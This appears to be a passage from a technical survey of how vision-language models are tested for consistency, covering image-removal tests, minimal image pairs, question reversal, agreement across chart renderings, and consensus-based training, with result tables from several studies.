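The opposite mistake is also possible, because an answer can change when the image is removed even if it didn't depend on what the image showed. Sadanandan and Behzadan tested each question with five random replacement X-rays. Between 78% and 97% of Dangerous answers stayed the same, but so did 26% to 77% of Ideal ones. Some of the Ideal answers may have depended mainly on an X-ray being present. But random replacements often have the same correct answer as the original, so a model that reads X-rays well would also keep many of its answers.

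### Confidence doesn't separate the quadrants

If Dangerous answers had unusually low confidence, a hospital could screen them out without any further tests. Sadanandan and Behzadan measured confidence by entropy,

*H* = −Σ *p*(*c*) log *p*(*c*),

summed over the two answers. It is highest when "yes" and "no" are equally likely. On the Spanish X-rays, Dangerous answers had lower average entropy than Fragile ones, so a filter for uncertain answers would remove more of the Fragile answers and let the Dangerous ones through.

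Much of that difference would exist even if the image had no effect, since uncertain answers are the most likely to change when the question is paraphrased. It would be fairer to compare Dangerous answers with Ideal ones, which are also consistent. On this set, removing Fragile answers would also have improved MedGemma-4B's accuracy, because all but one of them were wrong.

The size of the change in probabilities is more informative than confidence alone. The average KL divergence between the probabilities with and without the image was 0.12 for Dangerous answers and 1.14 for Ideal ones. Removing the image noticeably shifted LLaVA-Rad's probabilities on nearly all the Spanish questions, with an average divergence of 0.26, but changed hardly any of its answers.

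### Does stability come at the cost of image use?

PSF-Med gives the clearest comparison between models of different sizes. Sadanandan and Behzadan tested three models on 2,499 Boston questions about whether a finding was present. Besides swap sensitivity, they reported *text-only agreement*, the share of answers that stay the same when a blank image replaces the X-ray. They measured accuracy on 1,842 questions with verified labels.

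| Model | Flip rate | Flip rate, blank image | Text-only agreement | Swap sensitivity | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma-27B | 9.4% | 15.2% | 85.0% | 19.6% | 74.8% |
| MedGemma-4B | 18.2% | 44.3% | 66.4% | 30.8% | 71.2% |
| CheXagent | 28.1% | 29.3% | 71.2% | 26.4% | 68.4% |

MedGemma-27B flipped about half as often as MedGemma-4B, and its answers changed less when the image changed. Sadanandan and Behzadan suggest that MedGemma-27B's consistency comes partly from the text. The second column supports this, since MedGemma-27B flipped less often without an X-ray than MedGemma-4B did with one. MedGemma-4B flipped far more often on blank images than on real X-rays, so the real X-rays seem to have stabilized its answers.

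But MedGemma-27B was also the most accurate of the three, and a model that reads images well and guesses well without them would have high text-only agreement too. CheXagent doesn't fit the proposed trade-off, since it flipped more than MedGemma-4B and also depended less on the image. Even the order of the two MedGemma models is uncertain. On the filtered paraphrases in the second version of PSF-Med, MedGemma-4B flipped on 6.7% of paraphrases of the Boston questions and MedGemma-27B on 10.6%.

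PSF-Med also contains a direct counterexample, in which a model became more consistent while its answers depended slightly more on the image. Together, switching off the feature linked to formal wording and rewriting every question into a fixed template reduced MedGemma-4B's flip rate from 15.6% to 9.2%. Text-only agreement fell from 66.4% to 62.4%, and swap sensitivity rose from 30.8% to 33.1%. Accuracy dropped by 2.1 points.

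Another result in PSF-Med suggests that answers can flip because the model uses the image too little. On 200 Spanish X-rays with boxes around the abnormality, the model's attention covered 8.4% of the box when the answer flipped and 14.2% when it didn't. If consistency simply traded off against image use, the first figure would be the higher one, though attention is only a rough indication of what a model uses.

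In *What Language Adds, and at What Cost*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran both kinds of test on pathology models that answer questions about tissue slides. SlideChat was the most consistent of four systems when they reworded multiple-choice questions. On 1,227 such questions, it scored 74.82% with the slide and 74.41% without it, and showing it the wrong slide made no detectable difference either. SlideChat's underlying language model scored only 43.52% without slides, so SlideChat apparently learned from its training data to answer these questions without using the slides.

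One of the other three systems, a text-only version of Qwen3 that can't use slides, was less consistent than SlideChat. Ignoring the image therefore doesn't guarantee consistency. A model that depends on the text can be very sensitive to its wording, and its answers stay the same only if it strongly tends towards particular ones.

### What the two tests offer together

LLaVA-Rad did well on the usual measures for the Spanish X-rays, with 82.6% accuracy, high confidence and a flip rate of 1.5%, but one extra run per question without the image showed that none of its 721 consistent answers needed the X-ray. Some may still be correct readings of the image, but these questions provide no evidence of that, so the low flip rate doesn't count in the model's favour.

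Comparing SlideChat's two answers to each question would show, without an answer key, whether the slides had little effect on its answers or whether gains and losses in accuracy cancelled out.

If a consistent answer changes when the image is removed, the image had some influence on it, and the evaluator can check whether the answer is right. If it stays the same, it could come from the image or the text, and is worth testing with opposite-label swaps and a measure such as SSP. With labels, the evaluator can also compare text-only agreement with the accuracy of the text-only guesses, to avoid penalizing a model for guessing well. Repeating the paraphrases without the image takes only a few more runs and can show whether the image was helping to keep the answers steady, as MedGemma-4B's rise from 18.2% to 44.3% illustrates.

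## Image and question pairs built so that the answer must change

Replacing an X-ray with one that has the opposite finding also changes the patient, so a model's answer may change for reasons other than the finding. Evaluators can avoid much of this problem by changing only one detail that decides the answer, such as the number of dots on a die or one word in a caption. The two versions form a *minimal pair*. Researchers first used such pairs to test language models, according to *MultiInpaintCOCO* (2026), and Winoground, a 2022 benchmark, adapted them to images. It asks models to match two pictures to two captions that contain the same words in a different order.

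A model that ignores the image can't be right on both images in a pair, such as the paired photographs of Goyal and colleagues. *Same Reward, Different Skills* (2026) proves this for models that always give their most probable answer.

### Three rates and their link to accuracy

Besides the flip rate, counted here over pairs, evaluators often report one or both of these:

- The *correct-flip rate* is the share of pairs in which both answers are right. Many papers call it pair accuracy, and in CARETS it was comprehensive accuracy.
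- The *collapse rate* covers only pairs with at least one right answer. It is the share of those pairs in which the model gives the same answer to both images. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *VisualFLIP*, introduced it.

A yes-or-no pair without a flip has exactly one right answer, so the CARETS formula applies with the flip rate in place of self-consistency:

accuracy = correct-flip rate + (1 − flip rate) / 2.

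Flips in which both answers are wrong are *wrong-way flips*:

wrong-way flips = flip rate − correct-flip rate

collapse rate = (1 − flip rate) / (1 − wrong-way flips)

Three models with an accuracy of 70% can therefore behave very differently:

| Flip rate | Correct-flip rate | Wrong-way flips | Collapse rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 70% | 30% | 0% |
| 60% | 50% | 10% | 44% |
| 40% | 40% | 0% | 60% |

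Suppose the question is whether the blue bar is taller than the green one. The model with a flip rate of 100% changes its answer after every edit, but in 30% of the pairs both answers are wrong, perhaps because it mixes up the colours in the legend. The model with a flip rate of 40% never gets both answers wrong, but it gives the same answer to both images in 60% of the pairs. If a model's errors on the two images were independent, its flip rate would be 58%, close to the rate in the middle row.

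The collapse rate leaves out pairs in which both answers are wrong, so the model that gets 30% of pairs backwards has a perfect collapse rate. It should be read together with the correct-flip rate.

When a question has more than two possible answers, a model can also be right on one image and give a different, wrong answer on the other. The flip rate then no longer determines the share of pairs with exactly one right answer, but that share still equals 2 × (accuracy − correct-flip rate).

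### VisualFLIP

VisualFLIP, from June 2026, has 687 pairs of images. The two images in a pair differ in a count, a property such as a colour or printed value, a position, or a rule such as the angle of a mirror in a laser diagram. Zhu and colleagues generated 515 of the pairs from 13 program templates. Each program draws an image from a list of objects and values and calculates the answer. It then changes one entry in the list and repeats both steps.

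The other 172 pairs start from illustrated problems in MathVision, a mathematics benchmark. Zhu and colleagues kept only problems where replacing the picture with noise noticeably shifted a model's probabilities for the answer options. A model then listed the relevant objects (for example, "left tray, weight=8kg"), people corrected the list, and an image generator made one change, such as 8 kg to 4 kg. People inspected all the pairs and dropped those with visible editing faults, an unclear answer, or "ceiling behavior", which presumably means that models nearly always solved them. Scores would probably be higher without this selection.

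Zhu and colleagues tested 24 models in May 2026, sending each pair's two images in separate calls. The last column below, calculated from their figures, gives the share of all pairs in which the model gave both images the same answer, which was right for only one of them.

| Model | Accuracy per image | Pair accuracy | Collapse rate | Repeated answer, one right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 87.5% | 81.2% | 7.3% | 7% |
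| GPT-5.5 | 84.4% | 78.6% | 5.8% | 5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 71.5% | 57.2% | 13.1% | 11% |
| MiMo-v2.5 | 65.0% | 51.0% | 9.6% | 8% |
| GPT-5-mini | 63.0% | 45.3% | 27.6% | 22% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 54.8% | 41.6% | 2.9% | 2% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 49.4% | 26.5% | 47.7% | 34% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 48.0% | 28.4% | 23.2% | 16% |
| GPT-4o | 46.9% | 23.3% | 50.6% | 36% |

Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-4o had almost the same accuracy, and each was wrong on both images in about three out of ten pairs. But GPT-4o gave the same answer for both images more than twice as often as Opus 4.6. Opus 4.6 more often changed its answer but still got one image wrong (24% of pairs, against 12% for GPT-4o).

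Kimi K2.6's very low collapse rate should be interpreted more cautiously. Zhu and colleagues point out that an empty reply never counts as a repeated answer, so a model that runs out of tokens before answering gets a lower collapse rate. They don't report how often each model ran out.

Models missed small changes most often. The collapse rate fell when Zhu and colleagues changed more of the objects that decided the answer. The rate was highest on tasks such as following a path and lowest on arithmetic. Tools for examining parts of an image helped little. Five models built on Qwen2.5-VL-7B with such tools had pair accuracies of 7% to 11%, compared with 9% for the original model.

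A model that repeats its answer may still have detected the change. *DominoBench* (2026) tests physical reasoning from still images, using pairs of scenes that have different outcomes for one person. Closed models gave the same answer to both scenes in 37% to 76% of pairs, but in only 15% to 37% when they also received the calculation that decides the outcome. Some models may have detected the difference but failed to work out its consequences, although the calculation may also have supplied details they had missed.

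Zhu and colleagues also checked whether models would change their answers after any edit. On five models, they compared the decisive edits with edits of the same size in parts of the image that didn't matter. Qwen3.6-Plus changed its answer after 96% of the decisive edits and 2% of the irrelevant ones. For GPT-5-mini the figures were 81% and 40%, so many of its changes may be due to instability. This control can't have used the same pairs and scoring as the main test, because Qwen3-VL-235B changed its answer after 76% of decisive edits in the control but at most 66% in the main test. It repeated its answer on at least 34% of the full set there.

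Results changed again when the model saw both images in one conversation instead of in separate calls. Qwen3.6-Plus's pair accuracy fell from 80.2% to 49.3% because it often kept its first answer after the image changed. Gemini 3.1 Pro's barely changed (77.1% to 76.6%), and GPT-4o's rose from 23.3% to 31.0%. Separate calls are the better test of whether a model can read each image, but the single-conversation test is closer to what happens when a user uploads a corrected chart halfway through a conversation.

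### Harmful and benign pairs

The same measures apply when the text changes. *Learning to Reason About Implicit Multimodal Harm* (Saha, Suresh and colleagues, 2026) studies memes in which the picture and the caption are each innocent alone but harmful together. One meme has a picture of a printer producing banknotes and the caption "make quick cash". In the paper's dataset, MuPHI, each benign counterpart has the same picture as the harmful meme but a different caption. The paper also uses pairs from Facebook's Hateful Memes dataset in which the caption stays the same and the picture changes. The caption "A truck that comes with a dishwasher" is harmless if the picture shows an appliance but misogynistic if it shows a woman.

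Using both kinds of pair matters because each tests only whether a model uses the part that changes. A model that ignored the image could get every MuPHI pair right, perhaps helped by the cheerful tone of many benign captions, but it would score zero on the Hateful Memes pairs.

Across 457 MuPHI pairs and 1,050 Hateful Memes pairs, nearly all models and prompts had flip rates below 50%. The highest correct-flip rates were 35% on MuPHI and 25% on Hateful Memes, and random guessing would give 25%. On MuPHI, the open models' main problem seems to be labelling too many memes as harmful. On a balanced test set of 96 memes, they correctly labelled 88% to 98% of the harmful ones but only 15% to 48% of the benign ones. This limits their correct-flip rate, which counts a pair only if both answers are right. GPT-5.5 correctly labelled 73% of the harmful memes and 90% of the benign ones.

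Saha and colleagues then trained three models with a reward for explaining how the picture and caption combine. Correct-flip rates rose for all three on both datasets, by up to 5.4 points. Accuracy can still fall if wrong-way flips rise more than correct ones. On the Hateful Memes pairs, Qwen2.5-VL's flip rate rose from 18.5% to 30.9% and its correct-flip rate from 16.3% to 20.6%. Wrong-way flips therefore rose from 2.2% to 10.3%, and by the formula above, accuracy on these pairs fell from 57.1% to 55.2%.

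The MuPHI pair results are also hard to reconcile with the ordinary test scores. After training on MuPHI's labels, Qwen2.5-VL scored about 90% on the balanced test set. At 90% accuracy, at most 20% of pairs can contain an error, so the correct-flip rate on the same items must be at least 80%. Saha and colleagues report 21.3% for the label-trained model, so the accuracy and the flip rate must come from different items, prompts or training data.

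### Reversing the question

Another way to make the answer change is to keep the image and reverse the question. Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do VLMs Perceive or Recall?*, do this with 27 classic visual illusions. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two lines of equal length look unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends. The researchers ask a model whether the lines are the same length and, separately, whether the lengths are different, then count how often the two answers are opposites. If the answers are opposites but both wrong, they call the pair *coherent but wrong*. These pairs are wrong-way flips, so the accuracy formula applies and gives the last column below.

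| Model | Opposite answers | Both right | Coherent but wrong | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 92.3% | 61.2% | 31.1% | 65.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 88.1% | 59.7% | 28.4% | 65.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 78.0% | 55.7% | 22.3% | 66.7% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 85.2% | 48.1% | 37.1% | 55.5% |

GPT-5 gave contradictory answers much less often than Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite but was slightly less accurate. Its consistency shows that it interpreted the reversed question correctly, but it often misjudged the lines. Qwen2.5-VL-3B, by contrast, gave the same answer to a question and its reversal 47% of the time, so many of its errors may have nothing to do with the picture.

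Sun and colleagues also altered the images so that, for example, the lines really did differ in length. GPT-5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 both averaged 48.1% across the original and altered illusions, with an image counted as correct only if both answers were right. GPT-5 scored 91.7% on the original illusions and 4.5% on the altered ones, while Haiku scored 45.5% and 50.7%. To test whether the alterations were just hard to see, they removed the arrowheads and similar patterns that create the illusions. On these control images, GPT-5 scored 96.6% before the alteration and 52.2% after it. GPT-5 therefore missed many differences even without the illusion, but it missed far more with it.

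They conclude that GPT-5 recalls the textbook answer. For 25 of the 27 illusions, that answer is that the two things are equal, straight, parallel or aligned. An instruction to ignore prior knowledge raised its score on altered size illusions from 2.0% to 66.0%, which they take as evidence that it can detect the changes. But its score on the originals fell from 98.3% to 14.1%, so the average of the two fell from about 50% to 40%. The instruction seems mostly to have replaced one default answer with the other.

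An evaluator can also change both the image and the question. *Towards Annotation-Free Validation of MLLMs* (2026) combines two images with two questions so that the answer to each question is "yes" for exactly one image and "no" for the other. It selects these sets from existing data, so no image needs editing. Random guessing would get all four answers right in one of 16 sets on average.

### Scores instead of answers

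Some models don't answer questions at all. An image-text encoder takes a picture and a caption and returns a score for how well they match. *Language-Guided Invariance Probing of Vision-Language Models* tests nine such encoders on captions of 40,000 photographs. It rewords each caption, and separately makes false versions by replacing one colour, number or object. With *s* as the matching score, it defines

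invariance error = average of |*s*(original) − *s*(reworded)|

sensitivity gap = average of *s*(original) − *s*(false)

positive rate = share of false captions for which *s*(original) > *s*(false)

Random guessing would give a positive rate of 50%. OpenCLIP ViT-H/14 reached 90.8%, with a gap of 0.050 and an invariance error of 0.010, so a false caption moved its score about five times as much as a rewording. SigLIP's base model at its higher resolution had a positive rate of 46.4% and a negative gap, which means that on average it scored the false captions slightly higher. Encoders can spread their scores over different ranges, so the positive rate is easier to compare between them than the gap or the invariance error. The better encoders did worst when a number changed. OpenCLIP ViT-H/14's positive rate was 76% for numbers and 96% for objects.

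A program made the false captions by swapping in words from simple lists, and nobody checked them against the photographs. If it changed "dog" to "person" in the caption of a photograph that shows both, the new caption may still be true.

Schmalfuss, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *PARC*, compare both kinds of change on multiple-choice questions, many of which show two pictures and ask, for instance, which animal has longer fur. Their consistency score, like self-consistency in CARETS, requires only that the answer stays or changes as it should, whether or not it is right. They then rescale each score so that 0 means random guessing and 1 means perfect. These are averages over 22 models:

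| Change | Correct answer | Rescaled consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Blur the image | Stays | 0.79 |
| Turn the question into an instruction | Stays | 0.78 |
| Brighten the image | Stays | 0.63 |
| Make the question wordier | Stays | 0.63 |
| Swap the left and right pictures | Changes | 0.46 |
| Add "not" to the question | Changes | 0.35 |
| Use an opposite ("shorter" for "longer") | Changes | 0.09 |
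| Replace the picture that was the right answer | Changes | 0.00 |

Models handled rewordings much better than changes of meaning, in both text and images. With two options, the zero in the last row means a flip rate of 50%. It doesn't mean the models were guessing, because their accuracy on these altered questions was about 67%. If accuracy on the originals were the same, models would get both versions right in 42% of pairs and both wrong in only 8%. Some of the language results may reflect odd wording, such as "Which animal has not longer fur?".

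### What an edit can change by accident

Reversing a question can make it easier to guess. If a question has three options and one right answer, adding "not" leaves two right answers, so the chance of guessing correctly rises from 33% to 67%. Schmalfuss and colleagues correct for this by calculating how much of the distance between chance and a perfect score a model covers:

rescaled score = (score − chance) / (1 − chance).

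A model that scores 60% on original questions and 75% on negated ones seems to do better on the negated questions, but its scores rescaled for chance are 0.40 and 0.25. (For scores below chance, the divisor is the chance score.) On one of the paper's datasets, models appeared to do better on negated questions until their scores were rescaled.

Edited images can also be harder or easier than the originals. A new number may be smaller or blurrier than the one it replaced, or the model may have seen the original problem during training. Reporting accuracy separately for originals and edits would reveal such a difference, as it does in the illusion study, but VisualFLIP reports only the average.

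Image editors may also leave traces that a model reacts to. *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) checks for this by having the same editor reproduce each image without changing its content. On 500 images, removing an object shifted Qwen3.5-9B's answer probabilities by about six percentage points more than reproducing the image did, so the editor's traces alone don't explain the shift.

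Other checks detect unintended changes to the image itself. *Uncovering Faithfulness Gaps in VLMs via Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing* (2026) uses a program to mark the region the edit should affect, then requires enough change inside that region and little outside it. *SafetyPairs* (2025) has a model answer roughly five yes-or-no questions on what should and shouldn't have changed, and rejects the edit if any answer is wrong. This second check takes few resources, but a checking model that makes the same mistakes as the models under test could approve a faulty pair.

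It also helps to choose edits that leave only one defensible answer. The instructions in *Distill the Visual Evidence, Not Just the Answer* (2026) allow a change to one object or attribute, and only if the change makes the old answer clearly false and one other option clearly true. Editing then succeeded for 4,396 of 5,079 images.

People still usually do the final check. In *Spatially Gated Diffusion for Localized Counterfactual Chest Radiograph Editing* (2026), two readers judged 240 requested chest X-ray edits without knowing which method had produced each image. An edit passed only if the finding had changed as requested, nothing else had changed, and the image had no serious artefacts. Even an edited X-ray that passes may not match how the patient's X-ray would look if the disease had really appeared or gone, so a model's answer to it is weaker evidence about real patients than its answer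 to a real X-ray. VisualFLIP relied on manual inspection alone, and Zhu and colleagues list the lack of a formal annotator study among its limitations. However, a program generated three quarters of VisualFLIP's pairs directly, so those pairs can't contain an image editor's mistakes.

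## When agreement predicts a correct answer

When two versions of a question share a single correct answer, every flip means at least one error. Each pair contains two answers, so

2 × (1 − accuracy) ≥ pairwise flip rate

accuracy ≤ 1 − (pairwise flip rate) / 2

where accuracy is the average over both answers in every pair. RadFM flips on 33.7% of the pairs on saillab's leaderboard, so its accuracy there can be at most about 83%, whatever the labels say.

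A low flip rate does not show whether a model is accurate. GPT-5-mini's flip rate of 5.1% on the Vietnamese X-rays is consistent with an accuracy of up to 97.4%, but its actual accuracy there was about 4%.

With more than two versions, the limit can be lower, because the share of correct answers can't exceed the share of the most common answer. If eight answers split four to four, 57% of the pairs disagree and the formula gives a maximum accuracy of 71%, but at most half of the answers can be right. Both limits assume a single acceptable answer. If 40 and 41 both count as correct readings of a bar, a model can switch between them without making an error.

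### Necessary but not sufficient

Dagan, Loginova and Batra (2025) argue in *CAST* that consistency is necessary but not sufficient for a model to be capable. They showed each model two photographs, asked it to list similarities, and then asked it whether each statement was true. The second time, the model saw the photographs, written descriptions of them, or both. GPT-4o-mini confirmed 90% of its statements when it saw the photographs again and 79% when it saw only the descriptions. For MiniCPM, the figures were 91% and 50%.

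The test needs no answer key, and Dagan and colleagues acknowledge that a model that confirmed every statement would get a perfect score. A lower score isn't always a fault, because a description may leave out a detail visible in the photograph, and a careful model would then refuse to confirm its own true statement.

In MM-R3, Chou and colleagues likewise call consistency necessary but not sufficient. By the formula above, a model that is right 90% of the time can flip its answer on at most 20% of pairs. But when a question has several reasonable answers, a model can give a different one each time and still be accurate.

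### Stable answers are right more often

Agreement can be useful evidence that an answer is correct, though it isn't proof. Rosenfeld and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-VL-7B's overall accuracy of 78.7% with its accuracy on questions where its answer never changed. Besides their 27 image edits, they used ten rewordings of each question and translations into 11 languages. The last column below is calculated from their figures.

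| Answer never changed under | Share of questions | Accuracy on these | Accuracy on the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewordings | 67% | 85% | 66% |
| Image edits | 71% | 88% | 56% |
| Translations | 61% | 87% | 66% |
| All three | 43% | 91% | 69% |

About one in eleven of the answers that stayed the same through all these changes was still wrong. The questions come from NaturalBench, which pairs each question with two images that have different answers, so a model can't do well by always answering "yes". Agreement may predict correctness less well on a test set without this pairing.

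One model's stability can also predict whether another model is right. Rosenfeld and colleagues recorded which kinds of edit changed the answers of small open models, then trained a simple classifier on these records to predict whether Gemini 2.0 Flash would answer correctly. At a setting where 92% of the answers it selected were correct, the classifier found 40% of Gemini's correct answers, while selecting by Gemini's own confidence found 21% at the same precision. The classifier probably detects questions that are easy for every model. It also needs labelled examples for training, which an evaluator without an answer key doesn't have.

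### The same chart drawn eight ways

In *When Does Consensus Mean Correctness?*, from August 2026, Khanbayov and Kurban measured how closely agreement and correctness are linked. Their program, RENDEQ, generates data, calculates the answer to a question about the data, and charts the data in eight styles, or renderings. The set has 1,050 questions across seven kinds of chart, and about 30% of the answers are numbers. They tested three open models on these questions: Qwen2.5-VL-7B, Qwen2.5-VL-3B and InternVL2-8B.

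For *K* versions of a question, agreement can be counted in two ways:

modal agreement = (versions that receive the most common answer) / *K*

pairwise agreement = (pairs of versions with the same answer) / (number of pairs)

If a model answers "Spain" five times, "Italy" twice and "France" once, modal agreement is 5/8, or 62.5%. Of the 28 pairs of answers, ten agree on "Spain" and one on "Italy", so pairwise agreement is 11/28, or 39%. For numerical answers, Khanbayov and Kurban use the median instead of the most common answer and count the versions within 5% of it.

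With few renderings, modal agreement is on average higher than the probability of the model's most likely answer, because chance helps decide which answer is most common. For example, a model might choose among four answers with probabilities of 50%, 20%, 20% and 10%. Two renderings then get the same answer 34% of the time (0.25 + 0.04 + 0.04 + 0.01). Modal agreement is 100% in those cases and 50% otherwise, so it averages 67%, although the model gives its most likely answer only half the time. With eight renderings, the average is about 54%. Pairwise agreement averages 34% for any number of renderings, so it is an unbiased estimate of the chance that two renderings agree.

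### How much agreement would guarantee a right answer

High agreement on a wrong answer is possible only if the model keeps making the same mistake. Khanbayov and Kurban turn this into a threshold. Let *p* be the probability that the model gives the correct answer on a random rendering, and *b* the probability of its most common wrong answer. All wrong answers together have probability 1 − *p*. Suppose the most common wrong answer makes up at most 1/*L* of that:

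*b* ≤ (1 − *p*) / *L*

If the model's most common answer is wrong, its probability is *b*, which can't exceed 1/*L*. An answer with a probability above 1/*L* must therefore be right.

- With *L* = 1, every wrong answer may be the same one. The threshold is 100%, so no amount of agreement proves anything.
- With *L* = 2, the threshold is 50%. If a wrong answer had a probability of 60%, the other wrong answers would need at least another 60%, which is impossible.
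- With *L* = 3, the threshold is 33%. A wrong answer at 40% would need the others to add up to at least 80%.

A yes-or-no question has only one wrong answer, so *L* is always 1. Agreement therefore can't guarantee that the answer to a yes-or-no question about an X-ray is right, no matter how many paraphrases the evaluator tries.

To see how varied the errors are, Khanbayov and Kurban estimated *L* for every non-numerical chart question on which a model's most common answer was wrong. The median was 1.33 for both Qwen models and 1.50 for InternVL2-8B, giving thresholds of 75% and 67%. In 27% to 31% of these cases, *L* was exactly 1. Khanbayov and Kurban suggest measuring *L* on generated charts and then applying the threshold to charts without an answer key. But the median can't provide a guarantee, since half of the wrong cases have an *L* at or below it. A guarantee would have to use the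 lowest value, which is 1.

The threshold also applies to the model's underlying probabilities, which eight renderings estimate only roughly. If a model never gives the correct answer and chooses between two wrong ones with equal probability, *L* is 2, yet there is a 73% chance that at least five of its eight answers will agree. An evaluator who saw five matching answers and applied the 50% threshold would wrongly conclude that the answer was right.

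The measurements show how often the model was wrong despite high agreement. A question counts as correct here if the model answered more than half of the question's renderings correctly.

| Renderings that agree | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Qwen2.5-VL-3B | InternVL2-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 of 8 | 90.5% | 86.1% | 92.3% |
| 7 of 8 | 81.0% | 80.0% | 85.6% |
| 6 of 8 | 57.8% | 54.5% | 68.1% |
| 5 of 8 | 47.2% | 37.5% | 44.1% |

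Agreement is clearly informative, but even when all eight answers matched, between 8% and 14% of the questions were wrong.

### Agreement compared with other signals

An evaluator could also look at the probabilities the model assigned to its answer's tokens, or ask about the same image several times with random sampling. Khanbayov and Kurban compared these signals by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. A useless signal scores 0.5. The last column is calculated from the differences they report.

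| Model | Agreement, eight renderings | Token probability | Agreement, same image eight times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.864 | 0.771 | 0.771 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 0.858 | 0.867 | 0.797 |
| InternVL2-8B | 0.907 | 0.875 | 0.750 |

Agreement across renderings predicted correct answers better than repeated sampling did on all three models. It beat token probability on two and tied with it on Qwen2.5-VL-3B. Combining agreement with token probability did better than token probability alone on every model.

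The scoring favors agreement, though. If the most common answer covers half of the renderings or fewer, the correct answer can't cover more than half, so the question almost automatically counts as wrong. Between 18% and 28% of the questions had agreement this low. The most common answer (or the median) was right on 5% to 7% more questions than the scoring counted as correct.

Results also differed by type of chart. Agreement predicted correct answers much better than token probability did on charts with logarithmic axes (0.969 against 0.835), but worse on scatter plots (0.804 against 0.903). Scatter plots accounted for 150 of the 215 questions on which Qwen2.5-VL-3B's most common answer was wrong, and many of those errors were nearly the same in every style, so redrawing the chart could not expose them.

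Taking the most common answer across renderings raised accuracy by 5.5 to 6.1 points over a single rendering. Voting over repeated samples of one image changed accuracy by −0.8 to 1.3 points. More renderings helped, except that two were slightly worse than one. If two numerical answers differ, their median is their average, which may be wrong even when one of them is right.

### The plotting library matters most

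Of all the style changes, switching between the plotting libraries matplotlib and plotly had the largest effect. Answers disagreed in 45.7% of pairs with different libraries and 35.5% of pairs with the same one, a difference of 10.2 points. Changing the labels on the bars added 4.3 points, and changing the direction of the bars added 1.9. The effects of the other features were too small to distinguish from zero. Because more than a third of pairs disagreed even when the library was the same, most of the disagreement must have other causes, perhaps small effects that add up or interact.

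A software error showed how much the choice of perturbation matters. In an earlier version of the experiment, a space in a folder name made plotly fail, and the program drew every chart with matplotlib instead. Token probability then appeared to beat agreement on all three models. Khanbayov and Kurban found the error when they tried to calculate the effect of the plotting library and saw that the library never varied. An evaluator who perturbs only features that rarely change a model's answers will get high agreement on both right and wrong answers.

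### Training a model on its own consensus

If agreement predicts correctness, a model could perhaps improve without labels by learning to give its most common answer every time. Khanbayov and Kurban tried this by training Qwen2.5-VL-7B with LoRA on 250 questions about five kinds of chart, using the model's majority answer over eight renderings as the training target. They kept 100 questions about pie charts and logarithmic axes for testing, and repeated the experiment five times with different data or random seeds.

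| Change in accuracy, range over five runs | Chart types used in training | Other chart types |
|---|---|---|
| Most common of eight answers | −3.6 to −21.2 points | −10.4 to −27.2 points |
| One rendering | −11.4 to +1.0 points | −8.4 to −18.8 points |

Agreement rose in every run on the chart types outside the training set, while accuracy fell. Khanbayov and Kurban explain that the training makes the most common answer more common without changing which answer it is. When the model was already wrong most of the time, as on scatter plots, training made its wrong answers more consistent. In two of the runs, its accuracy on scatter plots fell to between 0% and 6%.

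This explains why consensus training might fail to help, but it doesn't fully explain why accuracy fell. If the most common answers had stayed the same, voting accuracy would not have changed. Accuracy on single renderings should have risen, because the majority answer was right more often (70.1%) than the answer to one rendering (64.4%). The model may have overfitted to the 250 questions, and a run trained on the correct answers would help show whether it did.

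Pure consistency training can fail even more completely, as when it taught MedGemma-4B to answer "yes" to everything.

### Studies where consensus helped

Kaya, Elliott and Papadopoulos (2025), in *Efficient Test-Time Scaling for Small Vision-Language Models*, reported gains from a similar method. They made 16 versions of each input by altering the image and adding changes such as typing errors to the question. At each step of the reply, they averaged the model's token probabilities across the versions and chose the most probable token. In a second method, they also trained the model on the resulting answer before asking again. These are the results for SmolVLM2-2.2B, a small open model:

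| Benchmark | Original | Averaging | Averaging and training |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChartQA | 74.2 | 76.1 | 76.7 |
| OCRBench | 72.9 | 73.7 | 70.5 |
| OCRVQA | 0.0 | 12.6 | 13.8 |
| GQA | 0.0 | 5.5 | 13.5 |
| TextVQA | 73.2 | 72.4 | 70.5 |
| AI2D | 68.5 | 69.6 | 67.4 |
| MME-RealWorld | 27.8 | 31.9 | 31.4 |
| AMBER | 68.7 | 75.9 | 72.8 |
| COCO captions | 9.1 | 16.9 | 35.9 |
| Mean | 43.8 | 48.3 | 50.3 |

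Training added two points to the mean, but all of the gain came from GQA and COCO. On the other seven benchmarks, it lowered scores by an average of 1.3 points compared with averaging alone. The model originally scored exactly zero on GQA, which suggests that its replies were in a format the marking program couldn't accept. If so, part of the gain may come from learning the expected format. The COCO score measures overlap with reference captions, so it also depends on the form of the reply.

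The two studies therefore conflict less than their headline results suggest. Khanbayov and Kurban attribute the difference to how strongly agreement and correctness were linked initially, and note that the studies also used different images, models and averaging methods. Charts alone can't explain the difference, since ChartQA results improved in the earlier study. Another likely reason is that Kaya and colleagues restored the original weights before each new question, so a wrong consensus on one question couldn't affect the next. Khanbayov and Kurban kept the trained weights, and the largest losses were on chart types absent from training.

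In *Test-Time Consistency in Vision Language Models*, Chou and colleagues also adapt a model to one question at a time. They group similar answers, take the most frequent answer in the largest group as the label, and update the weights a few times so that every version moves towards it. They then keep whichever update gives the most similar answers. Qwen2-VL became far more consistent on all three MM-R3 tasks:

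| Task | Consistency before | Consistency after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reworded questions | 65.8% | 93.6% | 66.7% | 72.1% |
| Restyled images | 61.7% | 99.1% | 21.1% | 22.6% |
| Hidden objects | 34.6% | 99.5% | 29.1% | 30.4% |

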